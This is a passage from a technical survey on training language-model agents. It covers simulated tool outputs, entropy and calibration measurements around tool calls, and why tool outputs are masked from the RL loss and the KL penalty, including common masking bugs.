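Access to the environment can overcome this limit. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) had an agent plan a whole run using simulated tool outputs, then measured how often the plan succeeded in the real environment. In one version, the simulator predicted each output from a single prompt. In another, it could first make up to six read-only queries, such as looking up a database record, and process the results with Python.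 They also tested a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that the Qwen team trained as a simulator. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded with one simulated run each.

| Task set | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, single prompt | Trained simulator | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with read-only queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail (customer service) | 7.0 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| AppWorld Level 1 (everyday apps) | 17.1 | 17.8 | 40.3 |
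| OfficeBench, one app | 11.8 | 60.2 | 61.3 |

With one simulated run, letting the simulator make queries beats training it on all eight of the paper's task sets, though the margin varies widely. On OfficeBench tasks that involve one app, training works about as well as queries, so training can supply much of what the untrained model lacked there. With two apps, the trained simulator reaches 43.2%, against 62.1% with queries. On AppWorld, training barely helps on Level 1 but raises success on Level 2 from 5.6% to 17.2%, compared with 28.8% for queries. The remaining gap is consistent with some outputs depending on the contents of fictional users' accounts. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this hidden state, because the queries also come with more reasoning and the use of Python, and success depends on the agent's planning as well as on the simulated outputs.

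Li and colleagues also prove that it matters whether a simulator can choose each query after seeing the previous answer. Suppose the relevant fact is D lookups away, each lookup points to one of K possible next items, and the fact itself contains β bits. To keep the error rate at or below δ, the two approaches need:

queries chosen one at a time ≤ D + 1

queries chosen in advance ≥ (1 − δ − 1/β) × K^D

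For example, a customer record might point to one of ten accounts, the account to one of ten policies, and the policy to one of ten exceptions. With a ten-bit answer and an error rate of 10%, a simulator that follows the chain can answer with four queries, while one that has to choose all its queries in advance needs at least 800. A short summary of a large environment at the start of a prompt is therefore likely to leave out the detail that determines the next output.

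Live data is the hardest category in the Qwen results. Even with simulator training, the best web search score is 37.8, far below the best score in any other domain. A model may have seen some older web pages in training, but not recent pages or search rankings.

### What is known about true base checkpoints

The closest available measurements on true base checkpoints are the CRUXEval scores of Yu and colleagues' ten base models and a test in which Singhal and colleagues had midtrained checkpoints rebuild files from their git history. Both cover deterministic computation and give the model all the necessary information in the prompt, so neither measures how a base model handles a shell whose state it can't see.

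Base models may predict tool outputs better or worse than their post-trained versions. Post-training makes a model familiar with tool formats, which should lower its loss on wrappers and warnings. But it often trains only on actions, which may weaken the model's predictions of outputs. The released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored above the internal Qwen checkpoint's starting score on terminal outputs (46.1 vs. 32.8) but below it on software engineering (47.6 vs. 52.0). Both models had already had some fine-tuning. The 13.3-point gap on terminal outputs is larger than the 7.8 points the released model gained on that task from full simulator training.

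An experimenter could compare the models directly with little effort by scoring the 2,168 terminal transcripts with both Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-8B, since teacher forcing needs no harness or working tool calls. Reporting scores for the first few tokens of each output separately would show how well each model predicts whether a command succeeds. Swapping in an unrelated command and removing the command's echo from the output would show how much of the prediction depends on what the agent did.

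## What do entropy and calibration measurements show around tool calls?

Several teams have measured how the entropy of a model's predictions changes after it reads a tool's output. They measured entropy over action tokens, which the model writes itself, so the results show how uncertain the model is about its next step, not how well it predicted the tool's output.

### Entropy after a tool result

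*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent that used a search engine for factual questions with one that used a Python interpreter for calculations. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. It also tended to rise early in the agents' reasoning, but stayed below the level it reached after tool results. Search results raised entropy more than Python output did, though the tools may not be the only cause of this difference, because the two agents worked on different kinds of task.

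The team's training method, ARPO, uses these rises to decide where to explore. After each tool result, the agent writes a few more tokens, and ARPO compares their entropy with that of the first tokens in the run. If entropy has risen enough, ARPO branches, starting extra attempts from that point. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 55.3% across ten benchmarks when trained with ARPO, compared with 51.1% with GRPO. But accuracy fell when the team gave entropy too much weight in deciding where to branch.

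*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT in three harnesses on difficult exam questions and found that entropy often fell after tool results. A spike followed by a decline would fit both this finding and the rise that Dong and colleagues found, because *AlphaDiana* plots entropy against the number of tokens since the result, so its curves start about where that rise occurred. Entropy also declined in runs with wrong final answers, so the decline does not indicate that the agent will answer correctly.

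In another test with Gemma, on questions that include images, the pattern depended on the harness. Under OpenClaw, mean entropy was highest in runs with one tool call and lower in runs with more. Under OpenCode, among runs that ended in a wrong answer, mean entropy peaked at about four calls. These figures compare different runs, not successive moments in one run, so the trend may partly reflect question difficulty, since runs with more calls probably involved harder questions.

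Zhou and colleagues also compute entropy from only the most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. This can greatly understate the model's uncertainty. Suppose the top five tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and another 1,000 tokens share the remaining 0.2 equally. The full entropy is 4.2 bits, but the rescaled entropy of the top five is 1.9 bits.

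In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether entropy reveals the quality of a tool call. They compared the average entropy of an agent's reasoning just before and just after each call, and used a language model to judge whether the call was good. For a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, entropy fell by 0.025 on average after good calls and rose by 0.019 after poor ones (presumably in nats per token). A fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B gave similar averages. The researchers describe the fall after good calls as consistent, but Llama's entropy rose very slightly after good search calls.

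These changes are small, and they are compatible with a spike in entropy right after the tool result. Suppose entropy averages 0.50 nats before a call, then 1.00 for the first 30 tokens after the result and 0.38 for the next 170. The average over all 200 tokens is 0.47, slightly lower than before the call, even though entropy doubled in the first 30 tokens.

Low entropy can also accompany poor work. In *Doing More with Less Tokens*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents' low-entropy turns were more likely to contain repeated tool calls, excessive exploration or faulty commands. Copying from earlier in the transcript probably explains part of this.

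The two teams built nearly opposite training signals from their findings. Li, Wang and colleagues reward tool calls that lower entropy, and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on five benchmarks to 42.4%, from 38.9% with GRPO. Li, Jiang and colleagues penalise the 20% of turns with the lowest entropy. Their version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, against 59.2% with GRPO, and used about half as many tokens. Their method also rewards short runs directly, so the entropy penalty may not explain these gains. Both signals could be useful, since one uses the change in entropy and the other uses its level, but neither supports a general rule that confident agents are competent.

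### Low-probability tokens in runs from a base model

All the agents above appear to have had some post-training. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead started with Qwen2.5 base models, gave them a Python interpreter for maths problems, and trained them by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning. Training was smooth when the model could run code only once per problem, but unstable when it could run it over several turns.

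To find out why, the team plotted the probability of every token in one run. In the first turn, the model's own tokens had high probabilities, but some tokens in the interpreter's output had extremely low ones. The model's own text had low-probability stretches in the second and third turns, and by the fourth the model was writing nonsense. Entropy is the average surprisal of a model's own samples, so this is much the same as a rise in entropy.

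Xue and colleagues think that the interpreter's output is unlike the model's pretraining text and pushes it into unfamiliar territory. The model then samples unlikely tokens, which become part of its context and push it further. Unlikely tokens also produce large training updates. The size of the update for a sampled token c is proportional to

√(1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)²)

where P(c) is the token's probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, this term is about 0.014 when the model samples the first and 1.4 when it samples the second, a hundredfold difference.

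To fix this, they discard any run with a turn that contains neither a complete code block nor a final answer. With this filter, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 22.1% for a version trained without code. The filter's success shows that such runs damage training, but not that unfamiliar tool output caused them.

A single run is weak evidence about the cause, and faulty code would explain the same sequence. The code could produce an unexpected error message, which has a low probability even in a familiar format, and the error could make the model's predictions about the next step less certain. An experimenter could test whether unfamiliar formatting is the cause by presenting the same results in the style of a Jupyter notebook, which is common in pretraining text. If it is, the later tokens should become more probable.

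The untrained base models' scores suggest that the tool setting itself caused difficulty. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.9% of the MATH-500 problems without tools and 18.0% with them. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell less, from 43.1% to 37.0%. These scores include failures to write usable code, so they don't isolate the effect of reading the output.

| Source | Models measured | What was measured | Result |
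|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | not named for the pilot; the paper trains Qwen and Llama agents after SFT | entropy of the first tokens after a tool result | sharp rise |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT | entropy by position after a tool result, top tokens only | often falls |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B after SFT | mean entropy of reasoning before and after a call | mostly falls after good calls |
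| Li, Jiang and colleagues | coding agents; the paper trains Qwen3.5 models | mean entropy of a turn | low in many unproductive turns |
| Xue and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base models in reinforcement learning | token probabilities in one run | low probabilities build up |

Even the last row may not describe an untouched base model, since the plotted run could come from partway through training.

### What a rise in entropy can mean

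Dong and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between tool output and the model's own reasoning. This is one of several possible explanations, and the git example shows how they differ. In that example, the agent has just read the reflog and is about to write its next turn.

| Reading | In the git example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Real choice of action | `git cherry-pick`, `git merge` and `git show` are all sensible | sample many continuations and count the different commands |
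| New information | several commits are listed, and any of them could hold the lost work | supply an output with only one candidate |
| Unfamiliar format | the harness wraps the output in markers the model has rarely seen | show the same output in a common format |
| Free wording | "I found it" and "The reflog shows" lead to the same command | group the samples by command, not by wording |

New information can raise entropy even while it makes the agent better informed. An agent may be almost certain that `git reflog` is the right command to run, then have to choose among four hashes in the output. The larger rise after search results fits this explanation quite well, because a page of text gives an agent more to react to than a single number does.

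The first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool result are often commentary, so high entropy there can simply reflect free choice of wording. This explanation is the easiest to overlook. If an agent has four equally likely opening phrases and always runs the same command afterwards, the opening has 2 bits of entropy and the choice of command has none. Token entropy would then suggest a branching point even though every branch leads to the same command.

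### Calibration of base and post-trained models

Whether a model's probabilities deserve trust depends on their calibration, which entropy alone doesn't show. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI found the same for the base version of GPT-4, but calibration was worse after post-training.

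*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this to answers that a model writes itself. It found that nearly all the base models tested, including small ones, were calibrated on the meaning of their answers, however they worded them, provided they answered immediately. The paper's explanation is that next-token training uses a proper loss, which a model minimises by giving each outcome its true probability. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, but many later training stages do not. The base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than a third version further trained by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

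When base models reasoned before answering maths problems, they lost this calibration and became underconfident. Agents usually reason before they act, so good calibration on immediate answers may not carry over to them.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports the measurement closest to what a transcript requires. It tested 23 Pythia and Qwen base models on web text crawled in August 2026, with about 90,000 next-token predictions per model. It sorted the predictions into 15 bins by the probability of the top token, and compared that probability with how often the token was right. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points, so even a 14-million-parameter model can be well calibrated on ordinary text.

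A calibrated model can still make uninformative predictions, and calibration on web text doesn't guarantee calibration on tool output. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seed, the models disagreed more on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal proofs than on web text. This is a reason to test unusual formats separately, although disagreement between models is not a measure of calibration error.

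The available test of agents measures confidence in the final answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to state its confidence without tools, with a tool, and after reinforcement learning with that tool. The table gives its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

| Question set | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, after training | Accuracy after training |
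|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 19.8% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 77.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while Python made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results are noisy evidence that a model relies on too heavily, while running code gives definite feedback. But they tested search only on factual questions and Python only on maths, so the type of question could matter as much as the tool. Even with Python, the model was 87% confident in its wrong answers on a test where it got 18% right, so the practical improvement was modest.

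In a separate experiment, the team rewarded search agents for accurate confidence as well as correct answers, which cut the agents' calibration error by up to 68%. A trained agent's overconfidence therefore comes partly from what its training rewards. Both experiments measured the confidence that instruction-tuned models stated in words, so neither tests a base model's token probabilities.

### A calibration test for transcripts

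None of these studies measures how well calibrated a base model is on observation tokens. A quick first check is to compare the model's average entropy with its cross-entropy, which are equal if the model is fully calibrated. Qwen3-8B had a cross-entropy of 0.29 nats per token on one set of terminal outputs. If its average entropy on the same tokens were 0.20, it would be overconfident there. Equal values would not prove good calibration, though, because overconfidence on some tokens can cancel underconfidence on others.

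A full test would use transcripts recorded after the model's training data ends. The experimenter would score the real outputs by teacher forcing, recording the top token's probability at each position and whether that token was correct. They would then separate copied tokens from new ones, for example by counting a token as copied if the eight-token sequence ending with it appears earlier in the transcript.

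The following table uses invented numbers for 10,000 observation tokens to show why this separation matters.

| Mean probability of top token | All tokens: number | All: right | Copied: number | Copied: right | New: number | New: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2,000 | 55% | 400 | 75% | 1,600 | 50% |
| 75% | 2,000 | 75% | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,000 | 95% | 5,000 | 99% | 1,000 | 75% |

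This imaginary model has a calibration error of zero over all tokens, but it is underconfident on copied tokens, with an average error of 6.7 points, and overconfident on new ones, with an average error of 11.9. When it gives a new token a 95% probability, that token is right only three times in four. Anyone relying on the pooled result would therefore put too much trust in the model's predictions about a command's effects.

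The test should also compare formats that are common in pretraining text with rare ones. Python tracebacks and git output could serve as the common formats and a new harness's warnings as the rare ones, and string counts in an open corpus could confirm that their frequencies differ. These examples also differ in content, so a cleaner comparison would present the same result in a common layout and a rare one. If calibration worsened only in the rare layout, the likely cause would be lack of exposure to the format.

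The start of each output is worth analyzing separately, because it often shows whether the command succeeded. This analysis would also test whether training on forum posts has made a base model overpredict errors. For each command, an experimenter could add up the probability the model gives to openings that signal an error, then compare the average with the actual failure rate. An average of 30% when 10% of commands fail would suggest that the training has had this effect.

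The experimenter should also report random strings separately, because calibrated guesses on many such strings would lower the average error without reflecting any knowledge. Predictions within one transcript tend to be right or wrong together, so error bars should come from resampling whole transcripts, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did with whole web texts.

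## Why are tool outputs masked from the loss and the KL penalty?

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and receives a reward, and a training step then changes the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Most recipes apply that step only to action tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, argues that the tool wrote the output tokens, so "reinforcing or suppressing them is meaningless". The rule is right, but authorship can't be the whole reason for it, because in pretraining the model learns to predict text it did not write. The rest of the reason depends on what reinforcement learning is meant to maximise.

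### The environment factors cancel

Let hₜ be everything in the transcript before turn t, aₜ the agent's turn, and oₜ the output that follows. Write π for the policy, which is the model in training, and q for the environment. The probability of a transcript with T turns is then

P(transcript) = π(a₁ | h₁) × q(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × q(o₂ | h₂, a₂) × … × π(a_T | h_T)

The last turn is the final answer, so no tool output follows it. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same product.

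Training tries to raise the average reward. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, is the average over sampled transcripts of

reward × ∇ log P(transcript)

The logarithm turns the product into two sums:

log P(transcript) = Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ) + Σ log q(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Changing the model's weights changes only the first sum. Given the same repository and the same command, git prints the same text whatever the weights are, so the gradient of the second sum is zero. What remains is

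gradient = average of [reward × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

Each log π(aₜ | hₜ) is a sum over the tokens of that turn, so the result is a sum over action tokens. It does not include π(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ), the probability that the model would give to the tool's output, so masking tool outputs from the loss follows exactly from the objective. This also holds when outputs are random or depend on hidden state, as long as the weights affect them only through the agent's actions.

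The KL penalty simplifies in the same way. It compares the policy's transcripts with those the reference model would produce in the same environment:

KL = average of log [P_policy(transcript) / P_reference(transcript)] = average of Σ log [π(aₜ | hₜ) / ref(aₜ | hₜ)]

The average is over the policy's own transcripts. Every q factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the git example, the fresh hashes in the reflog output are equally improbable whichever model ran the command, so they add nothing to the divergence.

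The argument fails if the tool uses the model being trained, for example when an agent delegates part of a task to a copy of itself, because changing the weights then also changes the tool's output. The copy's tokens are also actions, and a developer can train on them in the context where the copy wrote them.

### What an unmasked policy loss does

Reinforcement learning methods usually weight each run by its advantage, which measures how much better the run did than expected. Without a mask, the update also multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the tool output's log-probability, log π(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ). This makes tool outputs more probable if the run succeeded and less probable if it failed, even though the environment returned them in both cases.

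Suppose four attempts at one task each download a package, and two of the downloads time out by chance. Only one attempt succeeds, and its download didn't time out. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the successful attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt −0.58. If the loss also applied these advantages to the tool outputs, the two timeout messages would get a total weight of −1.15 and the two normal messages +1.15. Training would then lower the probability the model assigns to timeouts, even though half of the downloads time out.

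Subtracting the mean reward doesn't cause this problem on action tokens. The average of ∇ log π over a model's own samples is zero, so subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged. Tool outputs are not sampled from the model, so the same subtraction changes the expected update to the model's predictions of them.

The log-probability of a real output has no lower limit, so this term doesn't limit how far training can push it down. GRPO and PPO, another common reinforcement learning method, both clip their updates, but clipping only slows the decline. With a clip range of 0.2, a batch stops pushing a token down once its probability has fallen by about 20%. Ten such batches could still take an error message from a probability of 0.5 to about 0.05.

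Surprising tool outputs also produce large updates, as Xue and colleagues' formula implies for any unlikely token. Consistent with this, *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that without the mask, the size of the gradient jumps when the environment returns unexpected text.

### What an unmasked KL term rewards

In practice, developers often estimate the KL divergence from the tokens in the transcript instead of computing it over every possible token. The simplest estimator is the log-ratio, log π − log ref, for each token that occurred. On action tokens, which come from the policy, its average is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. On observation tokens, which come from the environment, the average is something else. Adding and subtracting log q gives

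log π − log ref = (log q − log ref) − (log q − log π)

and averaging over the environment's outputs gives

average log-ratio = KL(q ‖ ref) − KL(q ‖ π)

The first term is fixed for a given context because the reference model is frozen. Changing the prediction can therefore reduce this penalty only by increasing the second term, which means predicting the environment less accurately.

The harm depends on whether the penalty is part of the loss or the reward. If it is part of the loss, the gradient directly lowers the probability of the real output. If it is part of the reward, as is common with PPO, the log-ratio only changes the run's reward, and the update still trains only on actions. The agent then gets a higher reward for commands whose outputs the reference model predicts better than the policy does, which is also unrelated to the task.

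GRPO usually uses a different estimator,

r − 1 − log r, where r = ref / π

This estimator is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give the token the same probability. On the policy's own tokens, r averages 1, so the estimator again averages to the KL divergence. On observation tokens, it is lowest when the policy gives each output the same probability as the reference model, regardless of what the environment returns. Minimizing it therefore pulls the policy's predictions toward the reference model's.

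The table shows the effect on a token that appeared in the output and had a probability of 0.1 under the reference model. The values apply when the penalty is part of the loss.

| Policy's probability | Log-ratio | GRPO estimator | Effect of the log-ratio | Effect of the GRPO estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.809 | lowers the probability | lowers the probability |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | lowers the probability | none |
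| 0.02 | −1.609 | 2.391 | lowers the probability | raises the probability |

In the first row, the policy predicts the output better than the reference model does, and both estimators penalise it. In the last row, the policy predicts the output worse than the reference does. The log-ratio rewards this, while the GRPO estimator penalises it. The slope of the GRPO estimator with respect to log π is 1 − r, so it pushes the policy back toward the reference five times as strongly in the last row as in the first.

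The GRPO estimator is less dangerous than the other because it can't drive predictions below the reference model's level indefinitely, but it still adds a constraint that isn't part of the KL divergence between transcripts. Computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at observation positions would have the same problem.

Published formulas often don't show which tokens the KL term covers. Su and colleagues explicitly average the policy loss over action tokens but write the KL penalty as a single term after it. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula in *Search-R1* and explain only in the text that the mask also applies to the KL loss. The pseudocode in *VAGEN* (2025), which trains agents that work with images, is clearer because it computes the penalty at each action token and adds it to that token's reward. Zou and colleagues train without a reference penalty,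 so the question doesn't arise.

A developer who uses an open library such as verl or TRL can test whether the installed version includes tool outputs in the KL term. They first give every run in a batch the same reward, which makes all the GRPO advantages zero and leaves only the KL term in the loss. They then change the reference model's recorded log-probability for one observation token and recompute the loss. If the loss changes, the KL term includes tool outputs. If the library puts the KL penalty in the reward instead, they can make the same change and check whether the reward changes.

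### What the mask leaves in place

The model still reads masked tool outputs as context; the mask only removes them as prediction targets. When the agent writes `git cherry-pick 650dba4`, each token depends on the reflog output above it, and gradients from the loss on those tokens flow back through the computation that processed the output. Training can therefore improve how a model uses tool outputs without scoring its predictions of them.

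Even when tool outputs are masked, how much the KL penalty restrains an agent depends partly on how familiar the reference model is with tool output. Suppose the policy gives `git cherry-pick` a probability of 0.9 after the reflog output. If the reference model gives it 0.45, choosing the command has a log-ratio of 0.69 nats. If the harness wraps the output in markers that were rare in the reference model's training data, and the reference model's probability falls to 0.009, the log-ratio is 4.6 nats, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

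The factorisation also settles borderline cases, because it depends on which process produced a token, not on what the token contains. In *R-Search* (2025), a search agent writes out the evidence it found in the retrieved documents. The training masks the documents but not the evidence. This is correct even where the agent copies a sentence word for word, because the agent generated the copied tokens.

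The opposite case occurs in Search-R1. When the model produces neither a valid search nor an answer, the harness inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." This text is in the agent's voice, but it belongs with the environment's tokens because the harness wrote it. The paper defines its mask only for generated and retrieved tokens, so the definition doesn't cover this text.

### Experiments with and without the mask

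Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO to answer questions using a search engine over Wikipedia. They trained with and without masking the retrieved passages and tested on seven question sets, counting only exact matches with the right answer as correct. Cheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test in *Agent-R1* with an instruction-tuned model and three question sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

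| Source | Model and method | With mask | Without mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base, PPO | 43.1 | 34.3 | 8.8 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B base, PPO | 30.3 | 26.2 | 4.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 38.77 | 37.22 | 1.55 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PPO without an advantage mask | 31.36 | 30.22 | 1.14 |

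The paper calls the improvement from the mask consistent, which is true of average accuracy in all four comparisons but not of every question set. The size of the benefit also varies a lot. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the mask raised accuracy on every set, by 6 to 13 points. With the 3-billion-parameter base model, accuracy was slightly higher without the mask on two of the seven sets, Musique (5.3% against 4.9%) and Bamboogle (10.4% against 8.8%), though the Bamboogle difference is only two answers out of 125.

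Neither paper reports repeated runs, so the 8.8-point gap could include a good deal of luck. Other training choices also matter as much. With the mask on, using GRPO instead of PPO lowered the same 7-billion-parameter base model's score from 43.1% to 35.0%. Jin and colleagues started from base models and Cheng and colleagues from an instruction-tuned one, which may explain part of the difference between their results, but the tasks and search tools also differed.

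Training without the mask was still useful. The unmasked 7-billion-parameter model beat a version that retrieved passages once and answered without further training, which scored 30.4%. *What Broke & Why* describes the result of omitting the mask as "nonsense gradients dressed up as learning", which is too strong for these experiments because the gradient still contains the correct update on the action tokens, with an error term added to it.

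For PPO, a different mask, the advantage mask, mattered more. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward at each point in a run, and computes advantages by comparing these estimates with what happened next. Cheng and colleagues use the advantage mask to align this calculation with the agent's tokens. When they turned it off but kept the loss mask, accuracy fell from 37.19% to 31.36%.

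*VAGEN* does such a calculation backwards through the run, skipping the observations between action tokens. Without the skip, long outputs can shrink the credit for earlier actions. If the method multiplies credit by 0.99 per token, a 500-token output between two commands reduces it to 0.7% of its original size. Jin and colleagues avoided this decay by setting both relevant factors to 1.

None of these experiments tests the KL mask separately. Jin and colleagues describe masking the KL loss for GRPO, but their comparison used PPO. They also gave the KL penalty a coefficient of only 0.001, which would turn the 0.809 in the earlier example into 0.0008, so most of the difference probably came from the policy loss. The case for masking the KL term rests on the derivation, and leaving it unmasked should do more harm as the coefficient and the length of the outputs increase.

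### Masking in supervised fine-tuning

Masking tool outputs from the loss is older than most reinforcement learning for language-model agents. AgentTuning (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on agent transcripts in a chat format and computed the loss only on the model's own output. Agent-FLAN (2024) rewrote similar data as ordinary conversation, where tool results take the place of user messages, which chat fine-tuning commonly excludes from the loss anyway. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues described the standard method as training on the actions and not using the observations as targets.

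*MaskSearch* (2025) masks retrieved text in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the reasons differ slightly. If the goal of fine-tuning is to match an expert's transcripts in the same environment, the q factors cancel as before, and only the action tokens remain. Leaving the outputs in does less obvious damage than in reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning has no negative advantages. Every real output gets a positive weight, so the model moves towards the environment's true distribution. Fine-tuning without the mask is therefore a coherent objective with a second goal, predicting tool outputs, whereas leaving them in the policy loss in reinforcement learning is a mistake. Whether the second goal helps an agent is an empirical question, and some teams now train on outputs deliberately.

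The same choice arises in distillation, where a small model learns to match a larger one's token probabilities. In *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) penalise the KL divergence between the two models on reasoning and action tokens, but not on observations. In one example, the agent searches for a tray and the game returns "You see a tray." The small model receives this text as input, but the loss excludes it.

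The paper gives two reasons for masking observations. They are deterministic feedback rather than agent behaviour, and training on them could make the small model overfit to fixed text. The argument for masking doesn't require determinism, because the environment factors cancel for random outputs too. Overfitting is plausible in a game with few templates, but the paper doesn't test for it, since it reports results only with observations excluded. It also notes that a developer could add a separate prediction loss on observations.

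### Masks that cover the wrong tokens

A correct masking rule can still fail in code, usually because the program converts the transcript from tokens to text and back. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that the harness has to decode the model's tokens into text to find the tool call. The most natural program then stores the conversation as a list of messages and converts the whole list back into tokens for training.

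That round trip doesn't always return the same tokens. A model may have written "hello" as `he` and `llo`, while the tokenizer encodes the word as a single token. The software that parses and rewrites tool calls can also change the spacing, the order of the arguments or the capitalisation of `false`. When the tokens differ, the training step computes gradients for tokens the model never sampled.

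The round trip can also shift the mask. Suppose a tool call originally took up positions 101 to 140, with the output starting at 141. After the round trip, the call is two tokens shorter, so the output starts at 139. A mask from the original run then marks the first two tokens of the output as actions, and every later boundary is also off by two. Even a small shift can therefore apply the loss to the first words of an error message, where it does the most harm.

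The solution is to never re-encode text decoded from the model's tokens. The program keeps the sampled tokens in one continuous buffer, uses the decoded text only to run the tool, and then appends the tokens of the tool's reply. It extends the mask at the same time, when the source of each token is certain. *Selective Rollout* also builds its mask during the run and stores it with the tokens.

The harness appends more than the tool's reply. In Hugging Face's example with Qwen2.5, a calculator returns the single character `4`, but the harness adds 18 tokens because it also closes the tool's turn and opens the model's next one. The mask has to cover all 18 tokens.

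This method needs a chat template (the rules for laying out a conversation) that leaves earlier text unchanged when a tool result arrives. Hugging Face checked the templates of 19 model families, and all but Qwen3's passed. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call only if the call is the last message, so appending the result removes the block and shifts everything after it. A one-line change to the template fixes this.

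The mask can also be off by one position even when the tokens are right. A language model predicts the next token at each position, so it predicts an action's first token at the position just before the action, which is usually part of a tool output. If a program uses the mask value for that position instead of the one for the token being predicted, it drops the first token of every action from the loss and trains on the first token of every tool output.

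*What Broke & Why* recommends automatic checks that the mask is as long as the token sequence, contains only zeros and ones, and marks at least one token. These checks are useful, but a shifted mask would pass all of them. A stricter check is to decode the marked tokens and compare them with the text the model generated. To catch the off-by-one error, the developer also has to check which predictions enter the loss.

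Agents that rewrite their own history cause a harder problem. Some harnesses delete old reasoning or replace dozens of turns with a summary when the context gets too long. Hugging Face concludes that the training objective is then undefined for the text before the last rewrite, and recommends treating all of that text as a prompt. This may leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of the tens of thousands in a long transcript.

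That sacrifice isn't always necessary, because the model still sampled each action from some definite context, and the factorisation works with that context in place of the full history. *Agentic RL*, Wolfe's overview of training methods, describes a framework by Cheng and colleagues that stores every step separately, with its original action tokens and the agent's state at the time. A developer can then score each action in the context where it was written, though this means processing more text. If the model wrote the summary itself, its tokens are actions too.

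### Averages that count masked tokens

The last common fault is to mask the tool outputs but still divide the loss by the full length of the transcript, which gives too little weight to runs with long tool outputs. GRPO often averages the loss over the tokens of each run, and Jin and colleagues divide by the number of tokens the model wrote.

Suppose two failed runs contain 300 action tokens each. The first also has 300 tokens of tool output, and the second has 9,700 because the agent printed a large file. Dividing each run's loss by its full length gives each action token a weight of 1/600 in the first run and 1/10,000 in the second, about 17 times less. Training would therefore penalize the agent less for failed runs in which it had printed a lot of text.

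Other methods average over all the tokens in a batch. Counting masked tokens in that average reduces every run's weight by the same factor, so the runs keep the same weights relative to each other. But the factor depends on how much tool output each batch contains, which makes the size of the training steps less predictable.

Batch-wide averages have another drawback, even when they count only the right tokens. *EviRover* (2026) points out that they give longer runs more influence, so an agent that repeats its searches gets a larger update for no good reason. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) compared batch-wide averaging with averaging within each run on tool use, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the same checkpoint for about 150 steps. Averaging within each run kept reward and tool use steady. With the batch-wide average, responses grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and the share cut off at the length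 limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%. Growth like this is a reason to check the averaging as well as the mask.

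## Does training on actions alone erode the prediction of tool outputs?

Masking tool outputs gives the correct policy gradient, but training on commands alone can also change the model's predictions of their results, because it uses the same weights for both. In the most direct test, by Zhang and colleagues, the predictions became worse than before training.

### The same transcripts with two masks

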